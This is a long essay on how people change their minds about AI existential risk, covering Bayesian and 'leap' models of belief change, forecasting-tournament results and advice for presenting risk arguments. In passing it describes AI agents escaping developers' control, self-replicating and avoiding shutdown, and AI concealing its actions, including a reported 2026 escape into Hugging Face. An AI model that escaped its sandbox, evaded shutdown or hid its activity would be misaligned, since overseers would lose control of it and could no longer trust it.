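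Whether conditioning explains the woman's change of view depends on what E was. It might have been an event she had already thought about, such as a leading company losing control of its agents within the year. If she had given that a probability of about 5%, and thought it about 33 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that wasn't, then conditioning explains her move to 40%. She could have told us these probabilities in advance, or shown them in the bets she would accept.

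E might instead have been the experience itself, an evening that felt just like that one. To model Suzumura's call this way, Dietrich and colleagues would have to give him prior credences about every pattern of sound that could have reached his eardrum, including accents he had never heard of. They say this takes "a heavy dose of fiction", though they accept that treating people as if they had such credences is sometimes useful. Diaconis and Zabell themselves called it "forced, unrealistic, or impossible" to assign prior probabilities to many kinds of sensory experience.

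A theorist could also let E be the proposition that the woman's credence will be 40% tomorrow. This always fits, but as Huttegger points out, it describes the effect of what she learned and not the cause. Citing it as the reason for her change of mind would be circular.

Two replies defend the representation. The philosopher David Lewis held that conditioning is advice for an ideal reasoner who never mistakes her evidence, and the theorem shows that someone who follows Jeffrey's rule has an ideal counterpart who conditions. That may help to justify the woman's new credence, but it doesn't explain how she came to have it. Brian Skyrms suggested that a machine could condition in its low-level code while its engineer, who sees only the higher level, observes credences shifting for no stated reason. Huttegger adds that people may do something similar unconsciously. If true, this would explain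 her change of view, but the theorem is no evidence for it, because the theorem would hold whatever was going on in her head.

A representation does commit its defender to a claim about what would have happened without E. If E was certain given catastrophe, then an evening without E should have lowered the woman's probability of catastrophe from 2% to zero. If E had a probability of 50% given catastrophe and 1.53% otherwise, her probability should have fallen to about 1%. The defender can make this drop as small as she likes by assigning E lower probabilities, but then very few people in the woman's position should have such an evening.

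By the expectation rule, a Bayesian's present credence is a weighted average of the ones she might end up with. Huttegger proves the converse, that we can represent any set of possible credences that obeys this rule as the results of learning different things. Economists call such a set Bayes-plausible, and *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states the same result. If someone at 2% would go to 40% after reading Yudkowsky and Soares and to 5% after reading their critics, we can represent either change alone as conditioning, but not the two together, because every weighted average of 40% and 5% is above 2%.

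### Models that build in a leap

Some economists accept that people sometimes leap to a new view, and look for rules that describe the leap. In *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, Ortoleva (2010) imagines an investor who relies on one economic model and revises her beliefs within it by Bayesian updating. Then a financial crisis occurs that was very improbable under the model. She wonders whether she was using the wrong model all along, and chooses a new one.

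In the formal version, published in a journal in 2012, a person assigns weights to several possible priors and uses only the one with the greatest weight. If news arrives that had a probability above a fixed threshold under that prior, she conditions on it as usual. Otherwise she updates the weights on all her priors by Bayes's theorem, adopts the prior that now has the greatest weight, and conditions it on the news.

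Suppose a woman gives a weight of 0.9 to an outlook on which AI is a normal technology with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and 0.1 to an outlook on which the chance is 30%. Her threshold is 3%. She learns that AI agents have escaped their developer's control, which had a probability of 2% on the first outlook and 40% on the second. Multiplying the weights by these probabilities gives

first outlook: 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018

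second outlook: 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.040

The second outlook now has 0.040 / 0.058, or about 69%, of the weight. She adopts it completely, so her credence in catastrophe jumps from 1% to 30%. (For simplicity, the news does not change the chance of catastrophe within either outlook.) A Bayesian with the same weights would have averaged the two outlooks from the start, and her credence would have risen from 3.9% to 21%.

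The next table varies how surprising the news is on the first outlook and keeps its probability on the second at 40%.

| Probability of the news on the first outlook | Bayesian's new credence | New credence in Ortoleva's model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.3% | 1% |
| 4% | 16.3% | 1% |
| 2% | 21.0% | 30% |
| 0.5% | 27.1% | 30% |

In the second row, the second outlook has become more probable than the first, but she keeps the first because the news did not surprise her enough to make her reconsider. Under the same model, a person concerned about AI could also abandon that outlook all at once, after years of harmless AI use that the outlook had made very improbable.

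Ortoleva gives several reasons why somebody might rely on one outlook at a time. Working out what several models imply takes effort, people may dislike being reminded how little they know, and simple theories sometimes predict better than complicated ones. Samuel's difficulty in taking both AI stories seriously at once is consistent with this. If the threshold is zero, the person is an ordinary Bayesian, except that she has a way to respond to events she had given zero probability.

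Ortoleva requires that one prior always has strictly more weight than the rest. Without this condition, a modeller could give equal weight to every conceivable prior and account for any change of belief, which would make the model as empty as an unrestricted use of Jeffrey's rule. A supporter of the leap account has the same problem if they call every surprising conversion a change of paradigm without saying beforehand what would trigger one.

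In Ortoleva's model, the woman already has the second outlook on her list. *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) extends the model to people who become aware of a new possibility. In this version, a new idea is enough to make her reconsider, without any news or threshold. She extends each of her priors to cover the new possibility by reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities, and divides each prior's weight among its extended versions. Then she adopts the version with the greatest weight. Schipper asks why she should keep trusting her old ratios when the list of possibilities behind them has turned out to be defective. He thinks his rule may suit what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, which teach a person something she could not have learned any other way and can change what she cares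 about.

Schipper's main example carries over to AI. Suppose a woman gives 90% weight to an outlook on which AI is as likely to remain a tool as to be misused, and 10% to one on which it is twice as likely to remain a tool as to be misused. She then realises that in either case AI systems might conceal what they are doing. Reverse Bayesianism does not determine how she should divide her old credences between concealment and no concealment. If she sees ten equally good ways to divide them on the first outlook and only one on the second, each of the ten versions of the first outlook has 9% weight, while the one version of the second has 10%. She switches to the second outlook because that version has the most weight.

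This is a poor reason to switch. The ten versions of the first outlook differ about concealment, but they all assign equal probability to AI remaining a tool and AI being misused, and together they still have 90% of the weight. Schipper uses the example to show that even a tiny doubt about one's prior can change the old ratios. It also shows that a person who always adopts the prior with the most weight can change her mind because of how finely she happened to divide her options.

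### Telling the models apart

A record of one person's changing credence is not enough to tell whether they conditioned or made a leap. The jump from 1% to 30% meets Diaconis and Zabell's condition as easily as any other. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about a model in which observers see only people's choices. Any beliefs that would explain the choices could have come from Bayesian updating, so observers cannot use the choices to test whether people are Bayesian.

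Researchers also need to know what the person would have believed if things had gone differently. The woman in Ortoleva's model works with an outlook that gives the escape a 2% probability, and she would stay at 1% if it didn't happen. A Bayesian who also gave the escape a 2% probability, and who would go from 1% to 30% if it happened, would have to fall to about 0.4% if it didn't.

Another test would keep the likelihood ratio fixed and vary how surprising the news is. News with probabilities of 5% and 100% on the two outlooks has the same ratio as news with probabilities of 2% and 40%, so a Bayesian should end up at 21% in both cases. In Ortoleva's model, with a threshold of 3%, the woman stays at 1% in the first case and jumps to 30% in the second.

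Aina and Schneider (2026), in *Weighting Competing Models*, ran experiments that come close to the first test. Participants had to guess which of two bags a ball came from, starting at 50% for each. One of two "robots", chosen at random, had filled both bags, and participants knew how each robot would have done it. They saw the colour of the ball and were told what each robot's method implied about the bag. In one illustration, each bag holds six balls, all either purple or orange. The first robot puts one purple ball in bag A and three in bag B, and the second puts five in A and one in B.

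| Ball drawn | Chance of bag A if robot 1 filled the bags | Chance if robot 2 did | Robot that better fits the ball | Correct average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 25% | 83% | Robot 2 | 60% |
| Orange | 63% | 17% | Robot 1 | 43% |

A participant who always trusts the better-fitting robot will put the probability of bag A at 83% after a purple ball and 63% after an orange one. She becomes more confident in bag A whichever colour she sees, which no Bayesian can do. About a third of the answers in the main experiment followed this rule, and only 8% were Bayesian. Another 18% gave the robots equal weight, ignoring the ball's colour as evidence of which robot had filled the bags. When Aina and Schneider compared each participant's answers for the two colours, half of the pairs moved in the same direction. Someone who explains an AI system's bad behaviour by one theory and its good behaviour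 by another could likewise grow more worried, or more relaxed, whatever the system did.

These results support the part of Ortoleva's model in which people adopt one outlook whole. They do not test the threshold, since participants had no favourite robot to abandon. An experiment by de Filippis, Guarino and colleagues, in *Non-Bayesian updating in a social learning experiment*, bears on the threshold. Participants made a prediction after seeing somebody else's, and then received a private signal. They weighted the signal as a Bayesian would when it confirmed their first belief, but too heavily when it contradicted that belief. The experimenters explain this with a model in which people use a likelihood-ratio test to choose among priors.

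In Ortoleva's model, people react too little to mildly surprising news and too much to very surprising news, but Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. Both can be true, because the signals they studied came from a process people already understood and gave them no reason to doubt their whole outlook. People can also depart from Bayes's rule without making a leap. *Alternatives to Bayesian Updating* (Ortoleva, 2024) reviews models in which people question their priors, along with others based on mistakes, limited memory and wishful thinking. To show that a change of view about AI was a leap, a researcher would therefore have to find the pattern that a leap model predicts, not just a failure to condition.

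### What the leap account keeps

A supporter of the leap account can accept that a redescription exists and still hold that the woman's earlier credences did not determine where she ended up. Before her evening with the AI agent, she and a skeptical friend might have given the same answer to every question about AI that either could understand. The same experience could then have left her at 40% and her friend at 2%. A theorist could assign them different hidden credences about that experience, but would be choosing those credences to fit the result. The supporter's claim could also turn out to be false. If the woman had said in January that an evening like that would take her to about 40%, and that not having one would reassure her a little, the updating account would explain her change of mind better.

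The concession has a drawback, because Huttegger argues that being representable as conditioning is necessary for rational learning, though not sufficient. If a person's possible reactions, taken together, can't be represented this way, she can't defend them all as responses to what she might learn. She may answer that she was correcting a bad prior, as in Carlsmith's "oops" cases, but she still has to say why the new prior is better. In the example of the escaped agents, the woman can say that her new outlook made the news twenty times as probable as the old one did. Given the weights she started with, that supports a credence of 21%. Her credence is nine percentage points higher than that because she ignores the outlook she has just dropped, which still has a 31% chance of being right.

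## What happened when people were given the arguments?

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people who disagree about AI risk, asked them to persuade each other, and recorded how their estimates changed. Most estimates hardly changed. By contrast, at a public event at Harvard in 2026, a third of survey respondents raised their estimates within about an hour.

### Two attempts to settle the argument

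The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 forecasters included superforecasters and experts on AI and other dangers. They worked through four stages of discussion. The tournament offered rewards for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that helped others forecast accurately. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

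Some readers blamed the format. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never really encountered the arguments for extinction before, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was not enough. Others suspected that the experts had spent too much time among people who agreed with them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a smaller, more intensive follow-up that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran in April and May 2023. They called it an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to describe each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds.

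The eleven skeptics came from the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other people who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them. The two groups argued on an online forum for eight weeks, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

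| Estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptical, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptical, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

After eight weeks, the most worried skeptic was still less worried than the least worried member of the concerned group.

Even the small changes had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three cited how governments and the public were responding to AI after GPT-4's release, and one of these went from 60% to 30%. A fourth cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived, which may have come from the discussions. A fifth now thought it more likely that AI would take over without causing a catastrophe. The project counted only extinction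 or a collapse lasting a million years as a catastrophe, so someone could lower their estimate and still be just as worried about permanent disempowerment. The sixth gave no reason.

In odds, the concerned median fell by a quarter and the skeptical median rose by a fifth, which reduced the ratio between them from 333 to 208. That ratio stays constant when two people update on the same evidence and agree about its likelihoods, so shared evidence weighed in the same way can't fully explain the change. But these are medians of eleven people, and the skeptics' rise of 0.02 percentage points is too small to support much of a theory.

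### Did the two sides understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: poor engagement or misunderstanding, different expectations for the years up to 2030, different expectations for the longer run, and differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

The study found moderate evidence that the two groups understood each other's arguments. In a closing survey, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the groups' lists mostly matched. Both groups knew, for instance, that skeptics think killing everybody would be very hard, and that the concerned think nobody knows how to make advanced AI share human goals. However, a few participants complained that the other side had misread them.

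The lists differed in one place. Skeptics said that many things would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and the concerned group reported this argument correctly. The concerned group said that many things would all have to go right for humanity to survive. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that this argument was missing from the skeptics' account of their opponents' views.

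The choice between these two descriptions can matter more than any single fact. If extinction requires five independent failures, each with a 50% probability, the chance of extinction is about 3%. If survival instead requires five independent successes with the same probability, the chance of extinction is about 97%. A person has to decide which outcome is the default before she can list the steps that would prevent it.

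Small changes of mind are also common when scholars work with their opponents on other subjects. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theory, but often came away with a more nuanced understanding of the problem.

### Why the best crux would close so little of the gap

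If the two groups disagreed mainly about what would happen by 2030, they could expect to agree once they had seen it. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. For each of the best ones, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated how likely each participant should think a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

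Each crux received two scores. The value of information measures how much a person should expect the answer to change her own estimate. The value of discrimination measures how much two people should expect the answer to narrow their disagreement. The crux with the highest value of discrimination was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory.

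The researchers illustrate the score with a skeptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%. The researchers combine the two by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a compromise of about 22.2%. The expected gap is then

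0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

This is one point less than the present gap of 22.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%. They measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and appear to have applied the resulting percentage reduction to the 22.7 points. By either calculation, about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

A poor choice of question does not fully explain this. If Blake and Yael agreed on how likely the finding was, neither could expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average, so they could not expect the gap between them to shrink. The one-point reduction exists only because the compromise estimate of the finding's likelihood, 22.2%, is lower than Yael's 31.5%. If the finding is less likely than Yael thinks, Yael will probably become less worried.

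A very good crux is therefore an event that people consider more or less likely, but that would change their estimates of the risk to about the same figure. The researchers imagine Alice, who gives extinction a 1% chance, and Bob, who gives it 40%. Both would go to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and below 1% if it didn't. They disagree now because Alice thinks such growth is 1% likely and Bob thinks it is 44% likely, but they will almost agree once they know whether it happened.

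The finding would multiply Yael's odds of catastrophe by about 1.5 and Blake's by only 1.1, so it is weak evidence for both. It would move the median skeptic more, raising their estimate tenfold from 0.10% to 1%, but they thought there was only a 1% chance of this happening. By Carlsmith's 1/x rule, someone at 0.10% can give a tenfold rise at most a 10% chance.

On several other cruxes, people disagreed about which way to update. One was whether world economic growth would exceed 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten of the 22 participants said this would make a catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. People disagreed within both groups. Some took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that AI had become dangerously powerful.

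Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs by 2030, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not change their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people expect those they trust to change their minds only after learning something surprising, though simple conformity would produce the same answers.

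### Near agreement over a thousand years

Both groups expected powerful AI. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups also gave similar answers about a longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10.

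| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because medians of separate answers need not add up.)

The survey widened the list of outcomes and lengthened the time period, and the effects of these two changes can be separated. The median concerned participant's odds of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were 208 times the median skeptic's. For the wider list of outcomes by 2100, they were about 6.5 times as high, and over a thousand years, 1.6 times. So most of the narrowing in odds comes from counting outcomes less severe than extinction. In percentage points, however, the wider list increases the gap from 20 to 27, and the longer period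 then reduces it to 10.

The groups disagreed most about the chance that an AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 12% among the concerned and 0.02% among the skeptics, a 600-fold difference. For extinction through human misuse of AI, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%. The skeptics accepted that an AI could have dangerous goals, but saw no strong reason to expect it to have those out of the huge number possible. The concerned replied that a wide range of goals would give an AI reason to take resources from people.

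The two groups also disagreed about how fast AI would advance. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045. The median skeptic said 2450, and three skeptics said never. Skeptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and decisions not to deploy powerful systems. But they were not all relaxed about the risk, and one told the researchers that even a 1% risk is high.

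### How far to trust a long argument

Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to different starting points. The skeptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the large mammals that died out on most continents after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. The concerned were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

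The median skeptic was consistent in not counting theory as evidence of either danger or safety. One crux was whether, by 2030, most people who had thought carefully about AI alignment would agree on a theoretical solution to it. Both groups gave this a 5% chance. Such agreement would reduce the median concerned estimate to 2% but leave the median skeptical estimate unchanged.

Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about whether this was a difference of worldview. One pointed out that the concerned might trust such arguments only about AI, and so be making an exception for an idea they liked. Another thought that the subject forced them to argue this way. Skeptics can point out that no technology has wiped humanity out, but anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen. A third accepted the explanation but did not think it helped, because long arguments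 about the future are usually wrong whatever the reason for making them. This reader added that AI safety researchers would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while superforecasters had little to lose by admitting a mistake. The claim about superforecasters is doubtful, because their reputations rest on the methods that produced the low estimate.

A Bayesian could treat the reliability of each group's methods as a hypothesis and test it against the group's record. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* begins this test with 38 forecasts whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right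 and wrong* adds that superforecasters underestimated it more, and that language models did much better than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. AI's gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad came ten years earlier than the superforecasters had expected and five years earlier than the experts had.

These results do not show whether either group has since changed its estimate of the risk, because the check scored forecasts that participants stopped revising on 31 October 2022. The answers from 2023 suggest that impressive progress would not change the skeptics' estimates much on its own. The skeptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving new mathematical problems by 2030. Their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's median was 20% if it did and about 24% if it didn't, so a success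 would, if anything, have slightly lowered their estimate.

The two groups also disagreed about whether superforecasters would change their minds. The median skeptic gave a 5% chance that, by 2030, the tournament's median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more, while the median concerned participant gave a 30% chance. That is far more than the 8% that a superforecaster who starts at 0.38% can consistently give to such a rise in their own estimate.

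### What podcast guests disagree about

Twenty-two volunteers may not be typical, and the questions shaped what they discussed. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to analyse what guests said about AI on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, recorded over eight years. The models broke each opinion into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. They then compared optimists and pessimists in pairs, even if the two had never met, and identified "root" disagreements, which would remain if the others were settled. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 extracted arguments they checked.

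For existential risk, the models found contradictory conclusions in 7,526 pairs of arguments.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether well-behaved AIs could contain a failure before it becomes irreversible.

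This supports Rosenberg and colleagues' finding that the dispute is mainly about how AI will develop and what it will do. But the analysis has no separate category for people's standards of evidence. If LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree because one trusts a theoretical argument and the other wants a demonstration, the models will probably record that as a disagreement about causes. The study also compares people who already disagree, so it cannot show how anyone came to their view. Pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones (5.85 on average, against 5.47), but a difference that small would hardly explain why skeptics distrust long arguments for doom.

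### An hour at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a much shorter attempt to persuade people. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, of whom 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

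The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it, and 54 did not change it.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

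One other person had heard nothing about the subject. The fall among the ten self-described experts comes from only two people and could easily be chance. The absence of any rise is a little more informative, because if experts had been as likely to move up as the whole audience, there would have been only about a 2% chance that none of them did.

The study has serious weaknesses as a test of the arguments. People chose to attend an event with an alarming title, and only about half of those present completed both surveys. There was no control group that heard a different talk or just answered the same questions twice. Soares, the speaker, co-wrote both the book and the study, and Kestin, his co-author on the study, moderated. Attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. They also rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, when someone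 impressed by the talk might have concluded that they had known very little before.

Another result casts doubt on whether the rise lasts. Before the event, people who knew the arguments well gave roughly the same estimates as people who hardly knew them. By the end, the less familiar group gave higher estimates. If hearing the arguments permanently raises a person's estimate, the familiar group should have started with higher estimates. The effect may fade, or people who study the subject may also learn the counterarguments. Newcomers may also attend such an event only if they are already worried.

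### How each account explains the results

If people change their views by Bayesian updating, we should expect this contrast between the two studies. An argument a person already knows has a likelihood ratio of 1, so hearing it again should not change their view. The skeptics in the collaboration had already spent months on the subject, and the concerned participants worked on it. Many people at Harvard were hearing the arguments in detail for the first time, and those who knew the least changed their views the most.

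The contrast is also smaller than it looks. The Harvard audience's rise from 50.5% to 56.9% multiplies the odds by about 1.3. The same factor would take a skeptic from 0.10% to 0.13%, which is very close to what happened in the collaboration. The Harvard audience seems far more persuadable when the changes are measured in percentage points, because it began near 50%.

Supporters of the leap account can point out that after eight weeks of discussion, participants could state each other's arguments but still disagreed about which outcome needs explaining, which analogy fits and whose opinion counts. Those disagreements determined how they read the evidence, and more evidence did little to resolve them. The newcomers at Harvard may have gained a new way of seeing AI more than any particular fact.

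Both accounts can therefore explain why experienced people kept their views and newcomers changed theirs. But the updating account attributes the lasting gap to different priors and likelihoods, which is true almost by definition, and does not explain where those came from. The leap account has to explain why none of the 22 participants leapt, despite weeks of close contact with another worldview.

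The Harvard result is also a problem for the updating account. Anyone could have guessed that a talk by Soares would make the audience more worried. A Bayesian who knew who was speaking should already have allowed for this in her estimate, so she could not have expected the talk to raise it on average. One event does not prove that the audience departed from Bayesian updating, because the talk may have been better than people expected. The evidence would be much stronger if talks by concerned speakers reliably raised estimates and talks by skeptics reliably lowered them.

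### An experiment that could separate the accounts

Researchers could begin by asking people how their views would change if they learned certain things. Participants in the 2023 collaboration have already answered such questions, so the institute could return to them as the cruxes are settled. For example, Yael's estimate should be near 30.5% if evaluators find the dangerous abilities and near 19.4% if they do not. But Yael will have learned much else by 2030, so a different answer would be hard to interpret.

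An experiment that takes an afternoon would avoid this problem. Researchers could recruit people at all levels of concern, record their estimates and ask how they would respond to particular findings. They could then randomly assign each person to receive real findings they had not seen, a new description of facts they already knew, or something unrelated. In the first two groups, half of the material should argue for danger and half for safety, and people should know which they will get before they give their first estimate.

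Earlier experiments had found that a chatbot could weaken belief in conspiracy theories by presenting evidence tailored to each person, but it was unclear whether the evidence or the messenger was responsible. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment that separated the two by varying whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. The conversations weakened belief in both cases.

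If people updated by Bayes' rule, those who saw new findings should change their views by about as much as they had predicted, and the average change over many different messages should be close to zero. A new description of facts they already knew should change their views only if it gives them an argument they hadn't considered. The leap account would be supported if new descriptions changed people's views as much as new findings did, by amounts they hadn't predicted, and also changed how much weight they gave to evidence the message didn't mention. The researchers should ask everyone again a few weeks later, because a change that disappears by then may only have reflected what was on people's minds at the time.

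## How should arguments about AI risk be presented on each account?

Someone who has to talk about AI risk next week must decide what to say first and what to leave out without waiting for such an experiment. Each account leads to different advice, which applies equally to a concerned speaker who hopes to raise listeners' estimates of the risk and a skeptical one who hopes to lower them.

### If the listener updates

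A speaker should first find out which premise the listener doubts, because evidence for a premise she already accepts will barely move her. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* reviews a book by Yudkowsky and Soares that did not address the reviewer's main doubts. The reviewer finds that they argue at length for three premises: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and no existing plan would prevent this. They barely argue that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that just answers questions and has no long-term goals, or that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs. The reviewer had never found it implausible that a superintelligence could destroy us. She was unsure whether people could shape what an AI wants, both before and after reading the book.

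How much an argument changes a listener's estimate of the risk depends on which premise it supports. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody will build a superintelligence this century. If that happens, she gives a 95% chance that it could destroy us, a 5% chance that it would have long-term goals of its own, and a 40% chance that such goals would be fatal to us. Multiplying these gives a 0.95% risk. Making her certain that a superintelligence could destroy us would raise the total only to 1%, while persuading her that the chance of long-term goals is 20% would raise it to 3.8%.

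The speaker should then look for evidence whose likelihood ratio he and the listener both accept. Before describing a finding, he can ask her how probable it would be if catastrophe is coming and how probable if it is not. He should also ask how much a second finding adds to the first. Suppose an AI agent's escape from a test triples the odds of catastrophe, and another agent then escapes through the same weakness. Given the first escape, the second might have had a probability of 90% if catastrophe is coming and 75% if it is not. Its likelihood ratio is then only 1.2, so the two escapes together multiply the odds by 3.6 rather than 9.

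Finally, the speaker should say what would count against his claim. He might say that a serious escape within the next year is 60% likely if companies are losing control and 20% likely if they are not. An escape would then triple the odds that they are losing control, but a year without one would have to halve those odds, because 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

### If the listener has to make a leap

On the leap account, a list of premises may fail to persuade the listener, because she judges each one according to her own picture of AI. The speaker should instead describe his whole picture as it looks to someone who holds it. The listener can then try out what Camp calls a perspective before deciding whether to believe any of it.

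The Argument's reviewer helps adults imagine being the less intelligent party with a comparison from family life. Young children will lie to one parent about what the other said, without realising that parents text each other. They are astonished when a parent sees superglue on the floor and on their hands and works out who spilled it. The reviewer writes that human plans to trick or imprison a superintelligence resemble a cookie raid by five-year-olds.

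A speaker who follows this advice will use scenarios and examples freely and give the listener time. A listener who has just encountered a new picture of AI risk doesn't yet know how it applies to the next ten news stories she reads. The speaker might suggest that she spend a month reading the news with both the old picture and the new one in mind and then talk again, rather than press her for a probability that evening.

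Each added detail makes a scenario easier to imagine but less probable. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story in which an AI releases a virus that causes many rare cancers, so that people will turn to the AI for cures. They say they do not expect this particular story to come true, but a reader can still judge their whole case by how likely she finds the virus.

### One skeptic, two presentations

Nora puts AI risk at 0.1%. She agrees that AI is improving very fast, but she distrusts long theoretical arguments about machines that nobody has built.

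A speaker who thinks Nora changes her mind by updating would first ask what she would expect to see in the next few years if she were wrong. He would leave out charts of AI progress, which she already accepts, and at first the theory too. He would instead describe how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from the closed environment in which the company was testing them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nora might say that such an escape had a 30% probability if companies are on course to lose control of AI and 10% if they are not, because careless testing could also cause it. Her odds that companies are on course to lose control would then rise from 1:999 to 3:999, and her credence from 0.1% to 0.3%.

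The speaker may feel that he has failed, although he has tripled Nora's odds. To reach 10%, she would need evidence with a combined ratio of 111, or about five independent findings as strong as this one. He could make faster progress by asking about her distrust of theory, which lowers the weight of everything else he might say. They could look up the track record of theoretical arguments.

This presentation can fail even if Nora is fair, because she distrusts theoretical steps such as reasoning from today's systems to much stronger ones. If she thinks the escape was equally likely either way, the speaker can only wait for more incidents, and she may treat those the same way.

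A speaker who thinks his listener needs a leap would start from her existing belief in rapid progress. He would ask her to imagine an ordinary working day in 2035, when AI agents write a company's software, check each other's work and answer most of its mail. Then he would ask who in the building would notice if the agents were working towards something else. He would tell the Hugging Face story from beginning to end to illustrate that day, and leave out probabilities and most of the objections.

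Nora might find the story easier to follow than a chain of deductions. But every event in it is a step she would have questioned if he had stated it as a premise. She may notice this and conclude that he has disguised the kind of argument she distrusts. If she doesn't notice, the result could be worse. She might jump from 0.1% to 20%, which requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 250, when the story contains one incident to which she would give a ratio of 3.

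He could use both presentations if he has Nora write down her probabilities for the escape before she hears about 2035. If her estimate then rises further, they can ask which new consideration raised it. She might say she had never thought about who checks the checkers, and they can discuss that reason. If she can only say that the story stayed with her, she should probably go back to 0.3%.

### A skeptic talks to someone convinced of doom

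Omar is 99% sure that AI will kill everyone, and a skeptical friend wants to change his mind.

| | If Omar updates | If Omar has to make a leap |
|---|---|---|
| What the friend says first | "Which premise would you give up last, and what did it lead you to expect by now?" | A year-by-year account of AI that spreads slowly and often fails, while people fix what breaks |
| What she leaves out | Surveys he knows already, and jokes about earlier prophets of doom | Probabilities, and his arguments taken one at a time |
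| How it can fail | He expects weak AIs to behave well either way, so their good behaviour tells him nothing | He hears it as complacency, or as a story that stops before the dangerous part |

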